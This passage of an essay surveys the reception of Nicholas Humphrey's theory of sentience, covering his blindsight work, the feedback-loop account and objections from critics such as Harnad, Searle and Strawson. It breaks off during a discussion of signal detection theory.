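# Reception and criticism of Nicholas Humphrey's "Sentience" and his theory of consciousness

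## Humphrey's theory from A History of the Mind to the present

Nicholas Humphrey (born 1943) is an English theoretical psychologist, an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics and a member of Darwin College, Cambridge. He first became known for experiments on a monkey that could see without a visual cortex, and for the proposal, prompted by his time among mountain gorillas in Rwanda, that primates evolved intelligence to cope with one another. Since the early 1990s he has defended a theory of phenomenal consciousness, which is philosophers' term for experiences that feel like something to whoever has them, such as pain or the look of red. He holds that feelings began as actions. In his account, an early animal recoiled from a stimulus, its descendants kept the command to recoil but stopped recoiling, and the command, circling inside the brain, became the basis of the feeling.

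Humphrey first set out his theory in *A History of the Mind* (1992). He condensed it into an article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (Humphrey 2000) and returned to it in the book *Seeing Red* (2006). He followed that with *Soul Dust* (2011), which is largely about what consciousness is good for, and *Sentience*, which Oxford University Press published in 2022 and MIT Press in 2023. The most recent full statement is *Phenomenal consciousness* (Humphrey 2025), an article published in a Royal Society journal in November 2025. In these works, "sentience" means phenomenal consciousness of sensations. Other authors often use the word for the capacity to have good or bad feelings, and some of the disagreement over his views comes from that difference.

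### Sensation and perception

The theory rests on a distinction between sensation and perception, which Humphrey introduced in 2000 with a small exercise. When a person is looking at a red screen and it suddenly turns blue, two things change: their sensation of the light arriving at their eye, and their perception of the colour of an object in the room. In Humphrey's usage, sensation represents what is happening to a person at their sense organs and how they evaluate it, while perception represents objects and events in the outside world. He took the distinction from Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who observed that people confuse the two because they nearly always occur together.

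Humphrey holds that only sensations feel like something. On his account, recognising the shape of a distant cube does not feel like anything, and neither does believing that Paris is the capital of France. Many philosophers disagree, and in their view the theory would cover only part of conscious experience even if it were correct about sensations.

Humphrey's evidence that perception can occur without sensation is blindsight, the ability to respond to visual stimuli after damage to the primary visual cortex while reporting no visual sensation. By his account, his doctoral supervisor at Cambridge, Lawrence Weiskrantz, had removed the primary visual cortex of a rhesus monkey called Helen, and a year later she still seemed completely blind. But mammals also have an older pathway from the eye to the midbrain, which frogs use to see, and Helen's was intact. Humphrey sat with her and offered treats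 for any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple, and within a week for a small flashing light. After seven years she could run around a cluttered arena and pick peanuts off the floor. But she remained oddly unsure of herself, and when frightened she stumbled about as if in the dark.

Because a monkey cannot report what sensations it lacks, Weiskrantz turned to a human patient, DB, who had lost sight in half of his visual field after surgery on the visual cortex. DB insisted that he saw nothing there, but when Weiskrantz asked him to guess, DB correctly guessed the position and shape of objects, to his own astonishment. Researchers still argue over how complete the loss of sensation is in such patients. Humphrey accepted the apparent loss as real and asked what visual sensations add if an animal can see without them, and what sort of thing they are.

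His answer is that a sensation is a kind of action. In 2000, Humphrey compared a pain in the hand with a wave of the hand. The wave belongs to the person waving, involves a particular part of the body, is happening now, and has a style that distinguishes it from a smile or a knee-jerk. The person knows all of this directly because they are the one waving. He says the same is true of the pain, and he would rather speak of "paining" than of having a pain. He admits that the comparison fails in one respect, because waving hardly feels like anything.

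Humphrey recast sensation as an act of responding so that it could plausibly be identified with brain activity. He argued that a mental state can only be identical to a brain state if both are the same general kind of thing, just as E = mc³ must be wrong because the physical dimensions of its two sides do not match. A pain and a pattern of nerve signals seem hopelessly mismatched, but an act of responding is easier to match with nerve signals because brains ordinarily issue commands for responses. He still had to find a history that could turn such an act into a pattern of nerve signals, and to explain the extra quality that sensation has and a wave of the hand lacks.

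### From a wriggle to a loop

The history begins with an amoeba-like animal floating in an ancient sea. Light falls on it and chemicals stick to it. Some of these events are good for it and others are bad. Through natural selection, it comes to respond to each with a different local movement, wriggling "saltily" at salt and "redly" at red light. Humphrey calls such an evaluative response "sentition", a blend of "sensation" and "volition".

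Later, signals from the skin go to a ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that serves as a first brain, which sends commands back to the spot that was stimulated. The response is still a pure reflex, and the animal has no inner record of the event.

As the animal's life grows more complicated, it needs a record of what is happening to it so that it can plan. The outgoing command for its response already carries the necessary information, namely where the stimulus is, what kind it is, and whether to welcome or avoid it. The brain therefore keeps a copy of this command instead of evolving a new analysis of the incoming signals. Physiologists call this an efference copy and know it chiefly as the means by which a brain discounts the effects of its own movements. In Humphrey's account, the animal also uses it to find out what is happening to it, by monitoring what it is doing about the stimulus.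 Perception develops in parallel through a separate channel, with the animal using the same stimulation to learn about the world beyond its skin. At this stage the animal has a forerunner of sensation, but one without any phenomenal quality.

Humphrey calls the next step privatization. A more independent animal no longer needs to wriggle whenever red light strikes it, but it still needs to know that the light is there, and it can only know this by reading its own commands. It therefore keeps issuing the commands, but they no longer move the body. In Humphrey's 2000 version, the commands turn back at points closer and closer to the brain along the incoming sensory nerve, until the whole circuit lies inside the brain. In his 2025 version, they target the brain's own map of the body, where the sense organs project.

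This creates a feedback loop in which the command alters the sensory activity that prompted it, and the altered activity prompts a new command. Responses that reached the skin had also affected the stimulus, but too slowly and indirectly to matter. In a short internal circuit, the activity can sustain itself for a while after the stimulus ends. Humphrey thinks this is why the present moment of sensation seems to have duration, or "thickness", which he says distinguishes a pain from a wave of the hand.

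The 2000 and 2025 versions differ on what happened after privatization. In the earlier version, natural selection largely drops out because the responses have become invisible and selection can no longer shape them. They drift, but keep the character of the old wriggles. In the later version, selection acts on the loops themselves, because small changes in the circuit produce large changes in the activity, some of which are beneficial. The special quality of sensation looks like a lucky by-product of short wiring in the earlier version, but the later version requires that quality to have been useful, so Humphrey has to explain what it was useful for.

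This process produces the ipsundrum, Humphrey's name for the self-generated loop activity that the subject reads as having phenomenal qualities. The word does not appear in the 2000 article and entered his books with *Soul Dust*. Humphrey explained its origin in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast (*Transcript of EP 311*). The psychologist Richard Gregory had built a wooden object that looks like an impossible triangle from one angle, and Humphrey named it the "Gregundrum". He formed "ipsundrum" from "conundrum" and the Latin *ipse* (self) to mean a conundrum that the brain makes for itself.

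### The mathematics of a delayed loop

What kind of activity could a loop like this hold? Humphrey's answer is an attractor, a pattern into which a system with feedback settles and which it then sustains. If what the loop does now depends on what it did on the previous circuit, he argues, a delay differential equation will govern it. He names this type of equation in 2025 without writing one down. The general form is

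dx/dt = f(x(t), x(t − τ))

Here x is the level of activity, t is time, and τ is the delay, the time a signal takes to go round. The rate of change depends on both the present level and the level one delay ago. To predict x, you need every value it took over the preceding interval of length τ, not just its present value as in an ordinary equation in one variable. Because that is infinitely many numbers, mathematicians say that the equation's space of possible states has infinitely many dimensions.

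A standard example is the Mackey-Glass equation, which Michael Mackey and Leon Glass published in 1977 as a model of how the body regulates its blood cells. It is an illustration of what delayed feedback can do and is not Humphrey's own model of the brain:

dx/dt = βx(t − τ) / (1 + x(t − τ)ⁿ) − γx(t)

The first term is delayed production and the second is steady loss. With the usual values β = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and n = 10, production at x = 1 is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 and loss is also 0.1, so x can stay constant there. If x has been at 1.1 for a while, production is about 0.06 and loss is 0.11, so x falls. If x has been at 0.9 for a while, production is about 0.13 and loss is 0.09, so x rises. The feedback pushes x towards 1 from either side, but it depends on a past value of x.

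Changing only the delay, τ, changes how the circuit behaves. When τ is short, x settles at 1. Once τ passes roughly 4.7, the corrections come late enough to overshoot, and x swings above and below 1 in a regular cycle. From about τ = 13, the cycle takes two swings to repeat, then four, and so on as τ increases. Near τ = 17, the motion becomes chaotic. It stays within fixed bounds but never exactly repeats, and two almost identical starting histories soon lead to quite different curves.

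That supports Humphrey's assumption that small changes in wiring can have dramatic effects, but it gives less support to other parts of his case. He speaks of attractors with potentially infinite dimensions. In this equation, the space of possible states has infinite dimensions, but the chaotic attractor at τ = 17 has only about two. Shortening the delay also makes the equation less chaotic, which fits poorly with his suggestion that faster nerves in warm-blooded animals helped to get the loops going, though whether a loop keeps going is separate from how complicated it is. On The Jim Rutt Show, he granted that nobody has yet seen the attractors he has in mind in a living brain.

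Humphrey distinguishes the attractor, a physical vehicle, from the brain's interpretation of it, so even on his account an attractor by itself is not a feeling. The loop need not be red to underlie a sensation of red, just as the ink in *Moby-Dick* need not be white to tell a story about a white whale. Closer To Truth's *Humphrey's Mental Representations and Brain Attractors*, a summary that he checked in January 2024, places phenomenal properties entirely at the stage of interpretation. He once called those properties an illusion but has since withdrawn the word.

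### What the feeling is for

Humphrey returns to blindsight to explain the function of phenomenal consciousness. DB did not regard his correct guesses as his own; to him, somebody else might have been doing the seeing. Humphrey concludes that if every sense were like that, the self would vanish. He argues that sensations with phenomenal quality give an animal a self that matters to it, and that an animal that values itself will look after its life with more conviction. This is a long extrapolation from DB, who lost sensation in half of one sense and kept his sense of self. Humphrey offers no patient who has lost all sensation.

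In *Soul Dust*, Humphrey emphasized enjoyment. According to *What Is It Like To Be Conscious?*, Standpoint's review of the book, he treated consciousness more as encouraging an animal, by making life worth living, than as giving it a skill.

The other half of the function is social, an idea Humphrey drew from watching gorillas at Dian Fossey's research camp in Rwanda. The gorillas had very large brains but, with plentiful food and few predators, seemed to have no use for them. Then he noticed their quarrels, rivalries and friendships. He decided that a gorilla has to be a psychologist to manage these, and that the natural way to work out what another gorilla is feeling is to imagine being in its place. Only an animal that knows what it is like to be itself can do this. In *Sentience*, Humphrey suggests that frogs may lack sentience because they do not need psychology in their lives.

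### Animals and machines

Two consequences of the theory have drawn the most comment, and the first concerns animals. If sentience requires both a brain that can support the loops and a way of life in which a strong sense of self is useful, most species will lack one or the other. Humphrey guesses that sentience arrived with warm-blooded animals around 200 million years ago and that only mammals and birds have it, though Leonardo's *Sentience*, a review of the book, quotes him as expecting a few "odd-ball" exceptions among them. In *Soul Dust*, according to Standpoint, he had instead placed the origin of sentience 300 million years ago, in the early reptiles from which mammals descend.

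Humphrey expects a sharp boundary between sentient and non-sentient species, because a feedback loop either sustains itself, like the howl when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, or dies out. He thinks sentient species may differ in degree, but that no species has only a faint trace of sentience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, his friend and collaborator, thought instead that consciousness diminishes by small steps.

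In the 2025 article, Humphrey now allows some of the excluded animals cognitive consciousness, meaning access to mental representations for reasoning and choice. In his view, bees, octopuses and frogs have only this kind, parrots, dogs and humans also have phenomenal consciousness, and worms and jellyfish have neither. He reached this view partly by watching his old films of Helen, in which she leans one way and then the other before choosing a path round an obstacle.

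The theory's second consequence concerns machines. Humphrey accepts that artificial intelligence already contains versions of cognitive consciousness, but he thinks this can exist without feeling, so a machine's intelligence is not evidence of sentience. On The Jim Rutt Show he said that present machines are "not there yet". The theory leaves open whether later machines could be sentient, since it requires a certain kind of feedback and a system that interprets the result in a certain way, but nothing that only living tissue could supply. However, Humphrey does not expect sentience to arise automatically as machines improve. He thinks a machine might learn to model other minds without it, and he would bet that phenomenal consciousness as it evolved on Earth exists nowhere else in the universe.

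## The objection that the theory does not explain felt experience

Suppose that evolution went exactly as Humphrey describes. Many critics think he would still not have explained why it feels like something to be in pain or to see red. The philosopher David Chalmers named this the hard problem of consciousness: why do physical processes in a brain come with felt experience at all? Applied to Humphrey's theory, the objection runs:

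1. Every stage of his sequence is a process. An animal responds to a stimulus, its brain copies the command, and the command circles in a loop.
2. Any such process could happen without anyone feeling anything.
3. If a process could happen without feeling, then describing the process does not explain the feeling.

Conclusion: Humphrey's sequence does not explain feeling.

Humphrey accepts the first premise. As a functionalist, he thinks a mental state is fully defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Most of the argument has been about the second premise. Philosophers often put it in terms of zombies, which are imagined beings that function exactly like conscious ones but feel nothing. If such beings are possible, functionalism is false.

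### The 2000 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Humphrey's 2000 article with ten commentaries and his response. In one commentary, *Closing the gap?*, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick largely agreed with Humphrey's diagnosis of the problem but doubted his solution. He asked readers to imagine a robot that responds to stimuli in the way Humphrey describes and monitors its own responses. The robot would seem to meet Humphrey's conditions, but there would be little reason to think it felt anything.

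Van Gulick's robot is simpler than the animals at the end of Humphrey's sequence, because it has no self-sustaining loop. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad addressed the loop in *Correlation vs. Causality* (2000): "I can design and implement recursive, self-sustaining loops fitting Humphrey's description easily." If his loops would feel nothing, he wanted to know what is different about the ones in an animal's brain.

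Harnad also looked for the point where Humphrey's evolutionary story introduces feeling without explaining it. He first found this in the amoeba-like animal, which has to tell good from bad and react to some stimuli with an "ow". He argued that the animal only needs to move away, so "ow" adds a feeling where a movement would do. This is a little unfair, since Humphrey soon adds that there is no reason to think the animal is aware of anything yet. Harnad's objection is stronger at the next stage, where the animal needs to represent the stimulation and "how it feels about it". If those words mean that the animal already feels something, Humphrey has assumed what he set out to explain. If they only mean that it is inclined to approach or avoid the stimulus, a zombie, which feels nothing, could do the same.

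Harnad mainly wanted a causal explanation of feeling. Humphrey had compared mind and brain to lightning and electrical discharge, which researchers might first find always occur together and later recognize as the same thing. Harnad replied that instruments can detect both the flash and the discharge, so a single theory can cover both, whereas only the person in pain has access to the pain. He also could see nothing left for the feeling to do if the brain process already gets the animal away from danger.

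The philosopher Andy Clark, who considered himself sympathetic, questioned the idea that people are directly aware of their pains because they produce them. He asked why knowing that you produce a pain should feel like anything, when knowing that Paris is the capital of France does not. To repair the theory, he suggested that an animal with direct access to how it is gathering information, for instance by sight rather than by hearing, will have to judge that seeing and hearing are different experiences.

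In *Conceiving the 'inconceivable'?* (2000), Christian de Quincey recalled his long-held conviction that subjective experience could not emerge from wholly objective matter. He supported most of Humphrey's theory but accused him of bringing in the "subjective present" at the last moment, though nothing in the functional account implied it. A signal that keeps circulating takes up time, but that does not mean anyone experiences that time. De Quincey concluded that the potential for a felt present must have been in the universe from the start. Gregg Caruso's *How to Solve the Mind-Body Problem* (2001), a review of the book edition of the symposium, reports that de Quincey called the thick moment Humphrey's "Achilles' heel". Caruso found the theory promising but agreed that its success depends on a better explanation of the thick moment.

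### Humphrey's replies

Humphrey told Clark in *In Reply* that knowledge of authorship plays no part in his theory. He argued that you can will something without knowing that you are willing it, and that you can likewise feel a response without knowing that you authored it. In his view, feeling is authoring a certain kind of response.

He also rejected Clark's repair, because he had evidence that perception does not indicate which sense produced it. After he trained the monkey Helen to reach for a flashing light on a stick, she immediately began reaching for a clicking loudspeaker too, and he struggled to teach her to respond only to the light. He thought Clark's idea would work better for sensation, which differs from one sense to another.

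Removing knowledge from the theory answers Clark's objection as he worded it, but the same question applies to authorship. Someone who waves is the author of the wave, and Humphrey had said that waving hardly feels like anything. He partly withdrew that remark because two other commentators, Ralph Ellis and Natika Newton, insisted that acting always feels like something. If they are right, authorship is a more plausible source of feeling, but it is less clear what privatization and the loop add.

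Humphrey conceded to Van Gulick that he might have picked the wrong features. He added that nobody could build the right robot without retracing much of evolutionary history. But he suspected that Van Gulick was reluctant to believe any explanation could succeed.

Humphrey generally answered that a functional account leaves nothing unexplained once it covers everything that distinguishes a person who is having a red sensation. He illustrated this with Michael Frayn's novel *The Tin Men*, in which a programmer is teaching computers to pray. When a colleague objects that a man who prays means it, the programmer replies that we find out whether a man means it by checking, for example, whether he is grinning or passing notes about lunch. If a computer passes every such test, he asks, what other tests are there? Humphrey did not claim that his own account of sensation was complete, only that it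 passed most of the tests and looked likely to pass the rest.

Humphrey challenged de Quincey to show how all the functional states could be in place without the felt present. A critic can answer that this is easy to imagine, but people can imagine impossible things. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen. Chemistry explains why there is no such water. In his original article, Humphrey had asked for an equally strong account, in which the identity of mind and brain is "transparently necessary", but he had not supplied one. In his reply, he admitted to "a big I.O.U." on authorship, which still needed technical work that he expected others to do.

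He thought one place they might look was dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time, which Ellis had recommended. The attractors in Humphrey's later work come from that field, but he uses them to explain the duration and richness of sensation and has not used them to say what an author is.

Humphrey was harshest about Harnad, whose position, he said, yields no predictions or tests. Whatever a machine did, Harnad could say that it did so without feeling. Humphrey compared him to churchmen who answered Darwin by saying that God had only made life look as if it had evolved. In a rejoinder, Harnad said it was "a bit premature to don the mantle of Darwin". He agreed that tests can show whether a machine performs a function but denied that they can show why performing it feels like anything.

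Humphrey is right that no experiment could satisfy Harnad, but that does not make his own theory explain more. Harnad's objection is also no reason to prefer a rival theory, because he thinks the problem is insoluble and would object to any proposed solution on the same grounds. Caruso likewise expected people who are troubled by zombies to find every functional account unsatisfying, however well developed.

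### Searle and the equation

John Searle made a different complaint in his 2006 review of *Seeing Red* for The New York Review of Books. To equate sensations with brain states, Humphrey relied on what he called "dual currency" concepts, descriptions such as "happening now" that can apply to both.

Searle argued that the mind side of Humphrey's equation includes feeling from the start, because Humphrey begins with sensations that everyone already knows are felt. The brain side can legitimately include only objective facts about the brain. Humphrey had included features such as command signals, internal loops, feedback and a precise match between output and input, but Searle wrote that however much Humphrey adds, it does not amount to feeling. If someone insists that these things cause feeling, then the causes explain it and the equation adds nothing.

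The shared descriptions show less than Humphrey needs. In the 2000 article, he pointed out that Mark Twain could be Samuel Clemens because both are people, but could not be Midsummer Day. Yet Mark Twain and Henry James are also both people, and they are not the same person. Finding that a sensation and a brain state are the same kind of thing removes one reason to think they cannot be identical, but it is not evidence that they are.

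Searle also denied that seeing red is an action, because he can choose whether to wave but not whether to see red when he stares at a red screen. This point is weaker, because Humphrey had described sensory responses as reflexes, which are involuntary.

Searle wanted a causal explanation like the germ theory of disease, one that identifies which brain processes cause conscious experience and how. Harnad's question would still apply to such a theory, because someone could accept that a certain process causes pain and still ask why it should cause any feeling. Searle expected that worry to fade, as the dispute over whether mechanisms could explain life had faded.

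Josh Weisberg admired the book in his *Nature* review but thought Humphrey had not resolved how feedback loops produce immediate awareness.

### Illusionism and phenomenal surrealism

In *Soul Dust*, Humphrey tried a different answer. He argued that nothing has phenomenal properties, because such properties are impossible. In his view, the brain only makes them seem to exist, just as Gregory's wooden object makes an impossible triangle seem to exist.

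This view is now called illusionism, a name Frankish (2016) proposed in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, where he counted Humphrey among its defenders. Illusionists have to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties, which Frankish calls the illusion problem, rather than how brain processes produce those properties. If illusionism is true, Humphrey's critics are right that he has not explained phenomenal feeling, but they wrongly assume that it exists.

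The philosopher Galen Strawson, reviewing *Soul Dust* for The Guardian (2011), called its central contentions "hopeless". He argued that if it seems to you that you are having an experience of red, then you are having one, so the supposed illusion is itself a conscious experience. He also rejected the puzzle Humphrey was trying to solve. In his view, physics gives us equations for matter without revealing its intrinsic nature, so we have no reason to be surprised that some matter is conscious.

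Frankish agrees that it would be self-defeating to explain an illusory feeling with a real one. But he thinks the seeming can consist of representations in the brain, or of a disposition to make certain judgments, neither of which has to feel like anything. Strawson's argument works only if every seeming is a feeling, which illusionists deny. Frankish accepts that illusionists still face the challenge of explaining why pain seems so vivid. Max Velmans doubted that Humphrey had met this challenge. In his review, *Can Evolutionary Theory Explain the Existence of Consciousness?* (2011), he accepted that consciousness gives existence a first-person meaning but found no convincing account in *Soul Dust* of how this could arise.

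Humphrey then stopped calling sensations illusory. In "Redder than Red" (2016), he proposed "phenomenal surrealism", the view that sensations represent stimulation truly but in an enriched form. He took "surreal" from Picasso, who used it for something more real than reality. According to a passage quoted in Marcinčinová's *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention* (2024), sensations record facts such as where and when a stimulus occurred, and use "a paintbox of phenomenal concepts" to depict how the subject feels about it. In *Sentience*, Humphrey wrote that these phenomenal properties might turn out to be non-physical and still be valid, because they belong to the subject's idea of what is happening. In 2025, he stated that the representation is not an illusion, because the subject "is not being misinformed about what is happening".

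Marcinčinová quotes Frankish's reply to the question of whether Humphrey had abandoned illusionism. Frankish said that Humphrey was defending the reality of our relation to stimuli, not the reality of phenomenal feels. Marcinčinová also thinks Humphrey's view is compatible with illusionism, since an illusion in Frankish's sense can carry valuable information and evolution could have designed it.

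They seem to be right. A sensation could mislead someone about the stimulus or about the experience itself, and Humphrey's denial covers only the stimulus. Someone with toothache can correctly learn from it that something is wrong with their tooth and that it is bad for them. But Humphrey holds that nothing in the brain need have the phenomenal quality the pain seems to have. His comparison with *Moby-Dick* does not remove the difficulty, because readers know they are reading a story, whereas someone with toothache takes the painfulness to be a real feature of their experience. If the painfulness is only part of how the brain describes the tooth, they are wrong about the experience even though they are right about the tooth. Strawson's objection therefore applies to surrealism as much as it did to the illusion in *Soul Dust*.

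### From identity to representation

Humphrey's statements about mind-brain identity raise a similar question. In a 2000 article, he assumed that every human mental state is identical to a brain state and devoted the article to making that identity intelligible. In 2025, he wrote that physical identity theories "have got off on the wrong foot" because their supporters try to explain how a brain process could have phenomenal properties. His main current example is integrated information theory, whose supporters identify an experience with the causal structure of its physical basis.

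Part of this restates his earlier view. In 2000 Humphrey already allowed that one type of sensation could be identical to different types of brain state if they did the same job. He was never looking for brain tissue with redness built into it, and he has remained a materialist.

But Humphrey did change his mind about what a sensation and its matching brain state must have in common. In 2000, he held that if a sensation resonated with itself, the brain state had to do so too. In 2025, he held that brain activity need not resemble what it represents, just as the ink in a novel about a whale does not resemble a whale. He has thus dropped the requirement that led him to treat sensation as an action. The theory still uses the old wriggles to explain where sensations came from and why they carry an evaluation.

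This avoids Searle's objection, since Humphrey no longer has to find phenomenal qualities on the brain side of an equation. It also makes his theory depend much more on whatever interprets the loop. A novel has a conscious reader, but Humphrey cannot put one inside the brain without assuming what he wants to explain. He calls the interpretation a "cognitive operation", and he thinks frogs and computers carry out cognitive operations without feeling anything. He has not said how this one works or why its result should feel, or even seem to feel, like something.

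### Harnad's objection in 2025

Harnad returned to the dispute on 16 November 2025, three days after the Royal Society published Humphrey's article in a collection on the evolutionary functions of consciousness. He reviewed the whole collection in *Pondering "consciousness"* (Harnad, 2025), a blog post written with ChatGPT. He separated two problems that he thought most of the contributors had treated as one. The first is how to tell which animals feel, given that only the animal itself can observe its feelings. The second is how and why feeling accompanies the things animals can do. In his view, the contributors had made progress only on the first.

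Harnad and ChatGPT described Humphrey as proposing that internalised efference copies make things "matter" to an animal. They asked how such copies come to be felt, and why things could not matter to an animal purely functionally, by guiding its behaviour. They also argued that the contrast between blindsight and normal sight shows only two kinds of information processing.

The post's summary of Humphrey is incomplete because it leaves out the later loops and the brain's reading of them, to which he attributes phenomenal quality. But the same question can just as easily be asked about them. Harnad and ChatGPT put much the same question to almost every other contributor, including those who think feeling is far more widespread among animals than Humphrey does.

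## The objection that the theory is speculative

Reviewers disagreed about whether *Sentience* was speculative. Riadh Abed and Paul St John-Smith (2023), writing in *The British Journal of Psychiatry*, thought it would be "a welcome relief" to readers wary of "unrestrained speculation" about consciousness. The reviewer in *Leonardo* quoted Humphrey's passage about an amoeba-like animal that wriggles "redly" and asked whether anyone would call it scientific.

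People who call the theory speculative may mean any of three things:

- Nobody can check the evolutionary story.
- Nobody has observed the brain mechanism.
- The evidence that Humphrey does offer fails to support his premises.

A critic can accept one of these charges and reject the others. Humphrey's story about ancient animals might be impossible to check even if the brain process it ends with is easy to look for. The story and the brain process might both be reasonable guesses even if he has misunderstood his patients.

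### The reception of *Sentience*

Abed and St John-Smith liked the book because it treats consciousness as a product of natural selection and makes testable predictions. Humphrey expects sentient species to show "qualiaphilia", or seeking out sensations for their own sake, for example by playing or masturbating. The reviewers did not think he had solved the hard problem.

These predictions test only Humphrey's view of what sentience does for an animal. They would be the same if sentience had evolved without any wriggling or depended on something other than a loop, so play in parrots is not evidence for his account of how sentience evolved or what mechanism produces it.

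Like Harnad, the reviewer for *Leonardo* accused Humphrey of giving feelings to the amoeba-like animal. Humphrey does not do so at that stage of his story, but the reviewer is right that the passage gives no evidence. The reviewer also mentions a slime mould, *Physarum polycephalum*, that learned to anticipate a regular change in its surroundings. In Humphrey's story, animals first gained a record of stimulation when their brains copied outgoing commands. A slime mould has no brain, so living things can evidently keep some record of events in other ways.

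Even friendly reviewers called the book speculative. Penguin Random House's page on the book quotes Kirkus Reviews, which praised "a stimulating exercise in experiment and speculation", and Fortean Times, which said that future writers would have to take "Humphrey's speculations seriously". New Scientist's reviewer, named as Philip Ball by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, found it "full of provocative ideas". The New Yorker titled its article "Nicholas Humphrey's Beautiful Theory of Mind". Publishers choose extracts that praise a book, so the extracts are weak evidence of whether the reviewers believed the theory. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book warmly for his Popular Science site, noted that the thesis was far from generally accepted.

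Humphrey is highly regarded in the field. *The Winner of the Dennett Prize 2026*, an announcement by the International Center for Consciousness Studies, reports that the prize committee chose him unanimously from 17 applications. The prize honours work in the tradition of Daniel Dennett, who was Humphrey's friend. The committee includes Keith Frankish, who had counted Humphrey among the illusionists, and Humphrey sat on it in 2025, when the first prize went to Andy Clark. The award recognises a career that includes the discovery of blindsight in monkeys, but is not evidence that his theory of consciousness is true.

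### A story offered as a proof of principle

In a 2025 article that cites no review of *Sentience*, Humphrey conceded much of the complaint about his history. He called his sequence "something of a try-on" and said it could be only partly right at best. He still thought that every step was plausible and that the end state could in principle produce sensations like ours. He liked to think this gave "a proof of principle" that a materialist explanation of phenomenal consciousness is possible.

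A sequence of events can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. If Humphrey's sequence had six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six happened would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates why Humphrey was wise to claim so little for the sequence as a whole.

A proof of principle does not need a true history. A biologist can show that eyes could have evolved in small steps by describing a possible series in which every stage is useful. Everyone agrees that the organ at the end of that series can see, but critics such as Harnad doubt that the loop at the end of Humphrey's series would feel anything. If they are right, even an accurate history would not prove that feeling could have evolved this way. Otherwise, mistakes about the early stages matter much less.

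The proposed history can also be checked to some extent, because some living animals might resemble its intermediate stages. One species might use copies of its motor commands to register a stimulus while still making the movement, and another might send commands that stop partway along a sensory nerve. Finding such animals would make the history more likely, but it would not show that our own ancestors evolved the same way.

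### What would count against the loop

The mechanism should be easier to test than the evolutionary history, because living human brains ought to contain it. A test would have to show that feedback carries response commands to the brain's map of the body, and that the activity outlasts the stimulus. Finding feedback during a sensation would not be enough, because feedback between brain areas is common.

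Finding ordinary, vivid sensation without the loop would damage the theory most. This would happen if researchers blocked the commands on their way to the body map and the person's pain felt exactly the same. It would also be a problem if sensation grew smoothly from nothing as the loop strengthened, because Humphrey says his attractors are all-or-nothing.

Finding a sustained loop in someone who reported no sensation would be less decisive against the theory than finding sensation without a loop. Humphrey now attributes phenomenal quality to the brain's interpretation of the loop, so he could answer that this person's brain had failed to interpret it in the right way.

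In his 2025 article, Humphrey places the loop between motor and sensory regions but cites no recording of one. He does not say how long its activity should last or what measurement would reveal it. He had already acknowledged on The Jim Rutt Show that nobody has seen the attractors. The objection that the mechanism is unobserved is therefore correct, and an experimenter would have to make the theory more precise before looking for it.

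### The Coke can and the Necker cube

Humphrey has more evidence for his premises, starting with the claim that sensation and perception are separate. This claim had doubters long before *Sentience*. Prospect's *The mystery of consciousness* (2007), an essay on *Seeing Red*, called the book the best account yet of how consciousness evolved. But the essayist was not convinced that sensation and perception could be separated, and was unsure about ever trusting a blindsight patient to fly a plane.

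In the 2000 symposium, Robert Van Gulick objected that when he looks at a red Coke can, the redness seems to be a property of the can rather than something happening to him. Humphrey asked him to imagine walking up to the can until he could see only a red blur. Because the sensation changes while the can stays the same, Humphrey concluded that the sensation must be about the image at Van Gulick's eyes. He added that visual sensations behave as if they were located at the eye, since they shift when you press on your eyeball and change colour when you put on dark glasses.

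This shows that what you experience depends on where you are and the state of your eyes, but not that you have two separate representations. Van Gulick could say that he has a single perception of the can, which includes how it looks from his position and changes as he moves.

Van Gulick had also suggested that sensation and perception might be stages of a single process. Humphrey replied with evidence from brain damage. In some cases of colour agnosia, he said, people have full colour sensations but cannot judge the colour of an object. Conversely, people with blindsight can guess the colour of a surface while reporting no sensation of it.

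The colour agnosia cases give Humphrey little support. If perception is a later stage of the same process as sensation, damage to that stage would leave sensation intact, as in these cases. The study he cites, which he co-wrote in 1969, is called *Varieties of colour anomia*. Anomia is difficulty with naming, and someone who cannot name a colour may still perceive it. Humphrey needs cases of perception without sensation to rule out a single process in which perception is built from sensation, so blindsight is his most important evidence.

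He has some evidence of this kind from elsewhere. One patient who felt nothing when someone touched his arm could still identify where the touch was. When asked how, he sometimes said he had smelled it and sometimes that he had heard it. And when a black mask passes in front of a coloured object, people with normal sight still perceive the hidden surface as coloured, although no light from it reaches their eyes. But they have just seen the object, so they may only be remembering or expecting the colour.

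John Searle challenged another of Humphrey's claims, that only sensations feel like something. He used the example of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations as you look at it. The image at the eye stays the same, so on Humphrey's theory the visual sensation should too. If only sensations are conscious, your experience shouldn't change when the cube flips, but Searle thought it obvious that it does.

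Humphrey agreed that something changes. He first considered that the two cubes might give different feelings of pleasure or displeasure, but thought this unlikely for a cube. He preferred to say that whenever we perceive an object, we form an implicit plan of action, such as reaching out to grasp it, and that this plan has a slight feel. He called such feels "agentic qualia". When the cube flips, the plan and its feel both change.

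This saves the theory, but a feeling of being ready to reach differently does not obviously explain why the cube itself seems to look different, with a corner that looked near now looking far away. It also makes counterexamples harder to find, because whenever someone reports a change in experience without a change in stimulation, Humphrey can attribute it to an unnoticed plan. To test the idea, researchers would need to measure these plans independently and check whether the experience still changes when the plans do not.

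Humphrey also suggested that agentic qualia might explain why some people with blindsight say that detecting an object does feel like something. The suggestion is reasonable, but it lets him accept reports of experience in the blind field without admitting that the patients have any visual sensation.

### Is blindsight faint conscious vision?

Some researchers think the patients do have visual sensation. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips argues that the usual understanding of blindsight is fundamentally mistaken, and that the patients' vision is conscious but so poor and unlike normal vision that they say they see nothing.

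His case draws on signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can detect a stimulus from how willing they are to say so. The measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

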